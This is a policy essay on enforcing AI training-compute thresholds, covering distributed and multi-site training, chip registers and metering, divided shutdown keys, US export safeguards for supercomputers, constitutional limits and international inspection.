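Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the compute used to train models over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year. At that rate, a training run of this kind would pass 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027. Epoch AI still thinks these projects are unlikely to gather as much compute as frontier developers this decade. Both could be true, because frontier developers will have moved far beyond 10^26 FLOP while the legal threshold stays there.

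Rahman simulated a much harder case, in which a developer trains for up to two years over ordinary internet connections, using clusters too small for any proposed register. In this model, spreading a run of 10^25 operations across such clusters costs about three times as much as doing it at one site. A run equivalent to 10^26 operations would need about $3.8 billion of hardware, while a single site could do the same amount of useful work in two years with about 3,900 H100s, for roughly $200 million at Rahman's prices. The separate clusters would waste about 60% of their operations, and their limited memory would force the developer to train a smaller model than it should. The result would be only about as good as a well-planned run of 2 × 10^25 operations.

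These estimates depend on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, so they could be far off at this scale. They suggest that a determined developer could avoid a rule based on the size of individual clusters, but at a very high price. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers it unlikely that anyone will ever train very powerful models, relative to the frontier of the time, on large numbers of home computers. If so, regulators could concentrate on data centres.

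Developers want to train across multiple sites because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity, so most such training will probably have nothing to do with evasion. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge single sites first.

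Training across sites also makes a run harder to stop. Google's latest method lets the other groups of chips continue when one fails. In simulations of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the chips did useful work 88% of the time when divided into eight groups, compared with 58% under ordinary training. The same design would let a run continue if one of several cloud providers suspended the developer, so a suspension order would have to reach every provider at about the same time to stop it.

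### From running models to training them

An operator can switch a GPU from running a finished model to training a new one within a day, just by loading different software. Approving a cluster for inference therefore gives little assurance about how it will be used a month later.

Some chips are better suited to inference, but enough of them can still train a large model. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and slightly faster memory, which makes it good at running models. At 40% utilisation, about 135,000 H20s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 145 days, if their network were good enough. A rule that approved the H20 as an inference chip without limiting the quantity would not prevent such a run.

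Chips that only run inference can also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, some chips generate a model's answers and others use the scored answers to update the model. The two groups can be far apart because an answer is only a few kilobytes of text, though the chips generating answers need an updated copy of the model from time to time. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used scattered machines to generate answers for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters.

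Inference can make up a large share of such a run. For a model with N parameters, generating a token (a word or part of one) takes about 2N operations, and learning from it takes about 6N. If the developer learns from every answer, generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If it generates four answers for each one it learns from, generation takes 8N operations for every 6N of learning, or 57% of the total. In that case, a provider that did not count computation declared as inference would miss more than half of the run.

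Workload classification helps only a little, because the chips that generate answers really are doing inference. The provider would have to ask where the answers go, or count all the customer's computing by default.

### Why Colossus 1 struggled to train Grok

Colossus 1's history is evidence that reconfiguration can be difficult in practice. In September 2024 Musk announced that the cluster had 100,000 H100s and would double in size within months. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had built it to train Grok 3. xAI then added newer chips as they became available, and by May 2026 the cluster had roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to an analysis by the South Korean broker Mirae Asset Securities, cited by Tom's Hardware.

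Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on Colossus 1 and two other campuses together. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), it ran into delays on the connections to those campuses, more than 10 miles away, and ageing network equipment made the problem worse. The mixture of chips was another obstacle, because in ordinary training the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at every step. SpaceX then rented the site to Anthropic, which uses it mainly for inference, where chips don't have to stay synchronised.

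This account comes from unnamed sources, and SpaceX didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to 卜's Chinese article about the report, *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*. Musk emphasised a different point in a post quoted by Willison, writing that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because training had already moved to Colossus 2.

Tom's Hardware links the mixture of chips to a reported utilisation of 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. Bug's Croatian article *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* attributes the 11% to The Information. The mixture alone can't explain such a low figure. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, and a GB200 chip is about 2.25 times as fast, so the cluster is as fast as about 245,000 H100s. If every chip ran at the speed of an H100, the cluster would lose only about a tenth of its capacity. The network and the software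 were probably more important. Distance by itself was also a small factor, since 10 miles of fibre adds less than 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip.

Google's experiments suggest that better methods can overcome some of these problems. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When the groups could continue without waiting, this rose to 100%, with similar scores on most tests. Frontier models are much larger, so the approach might not work as well on them.

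Even a cluster that performs badly can be large enough to matter for enforcement. At 11% utilisation, 220,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days instead of 13. SpaceX had good commercial reasons to use newer chips, but a developer with no permit and no access to other chips might accept the delay.

### Which rules survive a change of configuration

Rules differ in how easily the owner of approved equipment can make them obsolete.

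| What the rule fixes | What can undermine it |
|---|---|
| Type of chip | A larger number of weaker chips, or new firmware |
| Size of a connected cluster | Optical switching, or training across sites |
| Declared purpose | Different software |
| Total quantity of chips a company controls | Undeclared chips, or several owners acting together |
| Computing done, measured continuously | Tampering with the meter |
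| Who has custody of the chips | A custodian that is unwilling to act |

The first three can change without new hardware arriving at a site, or with hardware the rule doesn't restrict. The last three require someone to hide chips, tamper with equipment or cooperate in a breach, which takes more effort and leaves more evidence.

Limiting the number of chips works because rearranging them can't raise their peak speed. An H100 can do at most about 6.3 × 10^22 operations a year, even in 8-bit arithmetic, so a company with fewer than 1,600 of them can't reach 10^26 operations in a year, however it connects or programs them. Training across sites doesn't avoid this limit, because it wastes computing and so requires even more chips. For that reason, Rahman considers a chip register particularly effective against multi-site training. The register should also record memory, because small clusters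 with a lot of memory can train larger models. Rahman expects limits on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic to achieve little.

Above such a limit, the regulator needs a way to measure chip use. O'Gara and colleagues report James Petrie's view that clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, are a good measure because they are relatively easy to count and hard to falsify. Measuring memory transfers or energy as well would provide a check on the cycle count. A cycle count doesn't show whether a chip is doing training or inference, but this is an advantage here because the count stays valid when the work changes.

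Custody means that an identifiable party, such as a lessor, an operator or the issuer of a renewable licence, can still withhold the chips. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to weaken limits on cluster size and checks on what a whole cluster is doing the most. Licensing and location checks should be affected less, because each chip can be checked separately wherever the others are. Kryś and colleagues likewise think export controls will remain relevant.

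### The burden on ordinary users

Controls on quantity, metering and custody apply to people who do not intend to train a frontier model. A weather service, a drug company and a film studio may each use thousands of GPUs. A company may also need far more chips to serve its customers than to train its models, as Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 shows. Metering these users creates records that a competitor or a government could misuse. O'Gara and colleagues warn that distributed training could bring many more organisations under supervision, which would increase privacy concerns. Hardware controls can also fail, and in a cluster of thousands of chips even rare false alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

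The rules need not affect many organisations. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures cited by O'Gara and colleagues. A regulator could exempt anyone who controls fewer than 1,600 H100s or their equivalent, which would spare most universities and small companies. Owners who pooled their chips would lose the exemption.

That exemption would shrink if legislators lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would cover only about 160 H100s, and many more ordinary users would need a meter.

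A strict cap on chips would be especially hard to justify, since it would stop a company from serving more customers even if it never trained anything. A fairer rule would let companies hold as many chips as they like, require metering above a certain quantity, and require a permit only when the total computing could amount to a large training run. Companies that mostly run models would still have to explain regularly how they use their chips, and the regulator would need enough staff to check those explanations.

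## Which parties can hold control, and how it can be divided

Enforcing a permit rule requires measuring the computing, deciding whether a run breaks the rule, and stopping it if it does. A party that did all three alone would be powerful, and each candidate has some reason to misuse that power or not use it.

| Party | What it can see | How fast it can act | Whether it gains from compliance | Who can compel it | How it could abuse the power |
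|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its sales, and readings from customers that run its monitoring software | Months by refusing sales; seconds if it builds in a shutdown command | Usually not, since it profits from volume | Its home government | Favour big customers, or companies it has invested in |
| Lessor or lender | Payments, and any reports the contract requires | Days to months after a default | No, since it risks losing rent or interest | Courts and financial regulators | Use a minor breach to demand better terms |
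| Operator | Power and network links; as a cloud provider, also chip-hours | Minutes | No, unless it competes with the customer | The country where the site is | Suspend a rival or study its plans |
| Electricity supplier | Power drawn by the whole site | Minutes, but for every tenant | No, since it loses sales | Its energy regulator | Cut off innocent users |
| National government | Whatever the law makes others report | Hours in an emergency, months if a court intervenes | Yes, unless it wants to exempt its own projects | Its courts and legislature | Punish critics or coerce other countries |
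| International body | Whatever member states show its inspectors | Days to months | Yes, though it depends on its members for money | Its member states | Serve its most powerful members |

The operator has the most information and can act fastest, but it has no public duty and usually loses money by acting. A government can act for the public but relies on others for information. The electricity supplier is a poor choice for routine control, though a government might keep it in reserve for a site whose operator defies an order.

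### Sellers, hosts and governments with other interests

A chip designer that polices its own customers loses sales if it enforces the rules well. American computer makers faced this conflict of interest after January 1996, when the United States relaxed its export controls. They could sell fairly powerful machines to civilian users in Russia or China without a licence but needed one for military users, and they had to decide for themselves which kind of customer they had. *Export Controls* (1998), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the companies' records were incomplete. One company had listed resellers as the users of its computers and given the purpose of several sales as "resale". In 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S.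 Supercomputer*, Silicon Graphics admitted shipping one supercomputer to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and another, about twice as powerful, to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both without licences.

Some of these companies may have honestly misjudged their customers, since officials and industry representatives told GAO that sellers often couldn't tell a civilian user from a military one. Nvidia can now learn more about its customers, through tools such as Fleet Intelligence, but its financial interest in them is no weaker. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it might have to stop a company it partly owned from training. A chip designer is better suited to supplying tools, such as chips that can prove their identity, than to deciding who may train.

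A data-centre company that competes with its tenant may be too eager to enforce rules against it. SpaceX, for example, trains the Grok models and rents chips to Anthropic. If SpaceX also enforced a permit rule, it could stop its rival's training run at the most damaging moment and cite safety. Its income from Anthropic gives it a reason not to do so, but might also tempt it to overlook a real breach. Anthropic has restricted a customer's access for competitive reasons. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice.

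A rule could reduce this conflict by having the host report chip-hours and a regulator decide whether to suspend the tenant. The tenant should see the figures the host submits so that it can dispute them. The host would still need the power to act alone in an emergency, such as an attack on its network, but it should have to justify the suspension to the regulator within a day or two.

Governments have political interests, as a 2026 dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic showed. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and wrote that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Amazon,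 Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military, so Hegseth's statement, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have lost any compute because of the dispute. The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post, and Anthropic argued that it covered only the use of Claude in defence contracts. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to their other customers. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. In May SpaceX, a major military contractor, signed its agreements to rent chips to Anthropic.

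The number of companies involved probably protected Anthropic. Each supplier had its own lawyers, who could read the order and conclude that it didn't require their company to stop. If the department had held a shutdown key for Anthropic's chips, it could have turned them off on the day of the announcement, leaving Anthropic without them for the 27 days until the California ruling. The suppliers' independence would also cause delay if a government needed several of them to stop a dangerous training run.

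### Supercomputers under guard in India and China

The closest precedent for controlling how a customer uses computers after delivery comes from the 1980s and 1990s. The United States worried that foreign buyers would use American supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so it allowed some sales only with guards, lists of approved users and records of every job.

In October 1987 the United States and India signed agreements on the sale of a supercomputer and on future computer exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India wanted the machine for monsoon research. It imported a Cray the following year and, according to NDTV, Cray's staff sat and guarded it against misuse.

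Some evidence suggests that the guards made a difference. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes Indian press reports that aeronautical engineers tried and failed to get access to the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited these reports as proof that its safeguards worked. It had a commercial reason to do so, but the Indian newspapers were complaining about American high-handedness and had no reason to flatter the company.

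The US Commerce Department later published a standard plan, which users in countries of concern had to sign. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the terms:

- Only approved people may use the computer, and only for approved work. Remote access needs separate permission.
- Software records all use, and the user keeps the logs for at least two years.
- Security staff monitor the machine round the clock, inspect programs where necessary and remove any that the licence doesn't allow.
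- The user may not upgrade the computer or combine it with others without permission.
- American officials may inspect the site at short notice, including the programs, logs and users.

Military users and universities usually needed their own government to certify the plan as well, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. A remote site with full access to the computer might have to sign separately. In August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a signed plan with licence applications for high performance computers going to listed countries of concern.

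With a few changes, these terms would suit a permit for AI training. For example, the ban on combining machines addresses the regrouping of chips that makes limits on cluster size hard to enforce. But the plans depended on checks, which official reviews found rarely happened.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) reports that the US government had verified compliance with a supercomputer plan in only one Indian case, after allegations of tampering. The government found no conclusive evidence of tampering but revised the security measures. Embassy staff, who carried out most checks on sensitive exports, said they lacked the technical knowledge to detect misuse. Some embassies sent local employees alone to inspect facilities in their own country. In 1989 American inspectors in Iraq toured a plant and judged its owner a reliable recipient, but after the Gulf War UN inspectors found that it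 was a main contributor to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

Four years later GAO found that visits to supercomputers confirmed where a machine was but not how its owner used it. Scientists at the national laboratories thought owners could easily conceal how they used a machine. Experts could have checked by analysing the computer's internal data, but that would have been expensive and intrusive. Commerce officials said they might have reviewed usage logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded compliance with the plans as ultimately the exporter's responsibility, which left the checking to the companies that profited from the sales.

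A second GAO report titled *Export Controls*, from 1999, shows that a favourable check could mean little. Commerce rated all 104 checks it completed for exports in the 1998 fiscal year as favourable, meaning that someone had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with its licence. An unfinished check indicated that two computers might have been diverted to a military user. Another 286 exported computers had not been checked, nearly two-thirds of them in China.

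China had refused such visits for years. President George H. W. Bush nevertheless approved the sale of a Cray for Chinese weather forecasting five days before he left office in January 1993, over objections from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton*. China agreed to visits in June 1998, but a US House report, excerpted in *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, concluded that the conditions made the agreement useless. China treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that its own ministries carry out any check, which American embassy staff could attend only by invitation.

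Vendor staff sometimes saw more than officials did. The Next Platform interviewed Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who tuned weather software in Beijing and also monitored a later supercomputer there as a condition of its export licence. Every three months he sorted the logged jobs by program and user, and wrote a report that IBM passed to the US government. He had to look closely because, he said, nobody would name a file "NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe". He never found anything suspicious. There may well have been nothing to find, but someone could have hidden a job by giving it the name and running time of a weather model.

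Washington also exempted machines from the security plans as computers got faster. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a sale that officials first rejected because the site was off-limits to American staff. The government then raised its threshold for a supercomputer to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The machine fell below the new threshold and no longer needed a security plan, so the sale could go ahead.

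The US and India spent two years arguing over safeguards for a second Cray, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science, until India gave up in December 1992. By then Indian engineers had built a substitute, a supercomputer called Param, by linking as many as 256 ordinary processors. Auerbach reports that the newest version was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray and that the basic price was $350,000. Two Russian institutes bought Param and used it without American guards monitoring them. US officials were less impressed by India's computers and later estimated Param's speed at about 2,000 MTOPS, though India didn't let them test it. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear exports, thought the outcome vindicated American policy because India had at least had to do the work itself.

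In this system, the guard who controlled access and could turn a user away immediately had the best record. Guards with the same powers would be affordable for large AI clusters. Ten resident inspectors paid $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, less than 0.04% of the price of 220,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The inspectors would need to work for someone other than the chip seller. They would also need to read the logs daily, because a quarterly report would come too late for a cluster of that size.

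### Requiring three of five parties to agree

Splitting the power to shut down a cluster makes it harder for one party to misuse that power. In a k-of-n scheme, n parties hold keys and a command works only if at least k of them agree.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number, such as a signing key, among several holders. If two holders are needed to recover it, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line and reveal the secret, but a holder with only one point learns nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. A scheme that needs three holders uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. With newer methods, each holder separately produces part of the signature on a command, and nobody ever assembles the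 whole key.

The internet's address system already divides control of a key among several people. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the system's master signing key at two American sites, and at least three of each site's seven trusted volunteers must attend before staff can use it. Equipment faults, as well as absent volunteers, can delay its use. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a signing ceremony because a safe wouldn't open.

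Suppose five parties hold keys to a cluster's shutdown command and any three can use it. If someone proposes an unjustified shutdown, each holder wrongly consents with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least three do so is:

**10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1%**

The three terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five holders consenting, and the 10 and the 5 count the possible combinations of holders. When a shutdown is necessary, it fails if at least three holders refuse. If each wrongly refuses with a probability of 10%, the chance of failure is:

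**10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%**

A single holder with the same error rates would order a wrongful shutdown 5% of the time and fail to order a needed one 10% of the time. Requiring three of five improves on both figures. Other choices of k reduce one error at the expense of the other:

| Holders who must agree, of five | Wrongful shutdown | Needed shutdown fails |
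|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

These figures depend on the holders making their mistakes independently. Suppose that in 4% of cases a government puts pressure on all five, and each has an 80% chance of giving in. In the other 96% of cases, each has a chance of just under 2% of wrongly consenting. Each holder still wrongly consents 5% of the time overall, but the chance that at least three do so together rises to about 3.8%, more than 30 times the earlier figure. If all five always decided alike, the chance would be 5% and four of the keys would add no protection.

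Refusals can also be correlated. If three of the five holders are American companies, a US law could order them all to consent or forbid them all to cooperate, so the US government would control the outcome. If no government has authority over more than two holders, none could force or block a shutdown by its own orders alone. But if two rival governments each had authority over two holders, both would need the fifth, which would come under great pressure. The holders should also differ in who funds them, whose evidence they rely on and whose software they use to sign, because even honest holders will make the same mistake if they all trust the same faulty meter.

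Whether a cluster runs or stops by default matters as much as the number of keys. A shutdown command lets the cluster run until enough holders agree to stop it, while a renewable licence stops it unless enough holders agree to continue. If a cluster needed a new licence for every 10^25 operations, a permitted run of 10^26 would need ten. If three of five holders had to approve each licence, and each holder wrongly refused 10% of the time, the chance of at least one wrongful stop during the run would be about 8%. It would be safer to renew the licences of permitted runs automatically unless three holders objected.

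Five organisations in different countries may also need weeks to agree. The scheme could let any one holder pause a training run for 48 hours while the others examine the evidence, and require three holders to agree to extend the pause. By the figures in the table, 23% of unjustified requests would then cause a short pause. That may be tolerable if each holder can pause runs only a few times a year and has to explain each pause afterwards.

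Dividing the key doesn't restrain anyone who has another way to control the chips. An operator can still cut the power, and a designer that can sign new firmware may be able to remove the licence check. A law would have to forbid these parties to act outside the scheme, and changes to the firmware would also need several approvals.

### Limits on state power in US law

A government that holds a key, or orders others to use theirs, must also obey its own constitution. American law restricts how officials may search a data centre, take its equipment, shut it down or delegate those powers.

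The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry. Inspectors can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. The Court has exempted closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it listed only four (liquor, firearms, mining and car dismantling). It also held that year that hotels must have a chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before police inspect their guest registers. Data centres would probably get similar protection. A statute could provide for inspection warrants within hours, and for routine reports that cover only the facts a regulator needs.

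In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024), Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio suggest collecting only information such as whether a run has passed the threshold from chips, and not the training data. They also expect companies to resist being required to build inspection functions into their products. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and Apple fought the demand in court. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so the court never decided whether the government could force a company to provide such help.

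The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A ban on unpermitted training is probably not a taking, because the owner keeps the chips and can use them for other work. Seizing a lawful developer's cluster for public use would be a taking. Requiring owners to accept monitoring equipment is a harder case, because the Supreme Court held in 1982 that New York had authorised a taking by making a landlord accept a cable company's wires and small boxes on her building. A government-owned meter bolted to a private server looks rather similar, so it would be safer to require the owner to buy and install an approved meter. Regular inspections should be acceptable, since the Court said in 2021 that reasonable health and safety inspections generally aren't takings.

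Due process normally entitles owners to a hearing before the government deprives them of property, except in emergencies. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that lets inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it poses an imminent danger. The mine's operator can ask for temporary relief, and officials must answer within five days. A law on AI training could follow the same pattern, but its drafters would have to explain why stopping an unpermitted run was urgent, since a missing permit doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

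A president can't easily claim such powers without Congress. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. Since 2022 the Court has required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of major economic or political importance. Stopping frontier training would surely qualify.

Congress can't hand the decision to industry either. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. A statute that let SpaceX decide whether Anthropic could continue training would raise the same objection, but SpaceX could supply measurements to a public agency that decides. Foreign key-holders raise a related problem. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat decisions by the members of an environmental treaty as binding American law,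 partly because of doubts about delegating lawmaking to an international body. A safer statute would let an American official order the shutdown after the foreign holders consent.

The First Amendment limits officials' power to punish speech by pressuring the companies a speaker relies on. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York official who had allegedly pushed insurers and banks to drop the organisation because of its views. A developer could make a similar claim if officials pressed its cloud providers to cut it off for criticising the government. It would still need to get a court order quickly and show that the officials' safety reason was a pretext.

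### International inspection and custody

If rival countries agreed to limit training, each would want proof that the others were complying. But Ansari finds that in domestic regulation, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Ansari describes researcher Haydn Belfield's plan for a similar AI agency and a treaty on secure chips based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines chip registers and licences with hardware that halts after a fixed number of operations.

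The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the European one and would have prohibited DeepSeek's V3. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster at the limit could do little training. But 16 H100s cost only about $400,000, so the rule would cover many universities and ordinary companies. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement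 doesn't exist yet.

Inspectors would also need methods that a national government couldn't easily defeat. In a 2025 RAND report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer missed a violation 30% of the time and the failures were independent, all six would miss it about 0.07% of the time. As with divided keys, a common cause of failure would make a miss more likely. For example, a government that controlled the site could intimidate staff and tamper with the devices at the same time. Some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested, according to the report.

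Inspectors can report a violation but can't stop it, so some proposals put the chips in international custody. The IAEA has had custody of nuclear fuel since 2019, when it stocked a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply. Kazakhstan could in theory seize the uranium, but would have to enrich it further to make a bomb. A government that seized an AI cluster could start training on it the same day. Renewable licences would reduce this risk if foreign key-holders had to approve each renewal.

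If an agency owned the world's largest clusters, its directors or a powerful member state could be tempted to use them to train a model that nobody else was allowed to build. Inspection carries less of this risk because inspectors need access to records and meters but don't need to run programs on the chips.

Countries also disagree about who would be in charge. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, argues that letting American authorities track and disable chips would transfer enormous power to the United States. He compares this to the American F-35 fighter, which needs maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that Washington can withhold, even though the plane has no secret kill switch. The European Union wants to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but he cites a forecast of 11.7%, so Europe will probably depend on foreign chips for years, whatever it thinks of the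 controls.

Bernabei and colleagues note that France's AI commission saw even President Biden's reporting rules as a way to reinforce American dominance. Other countries building their own AI industries, such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, may likewise hesitate to join a US-led system. Giving each major region a key would partly address this objection, but a company that designs every chip can still change the system the keys control.

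The IAEA also took a long time to create. According to Bernabei and colleagues, seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control in 1946 and President Eisenhower's speech that restarted the effort. Negotiating the agency's statute took three more years, and the statute came into force a year later. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in 2026 would open in 2037, by which time most of the chips now in data centres would be obsolete.
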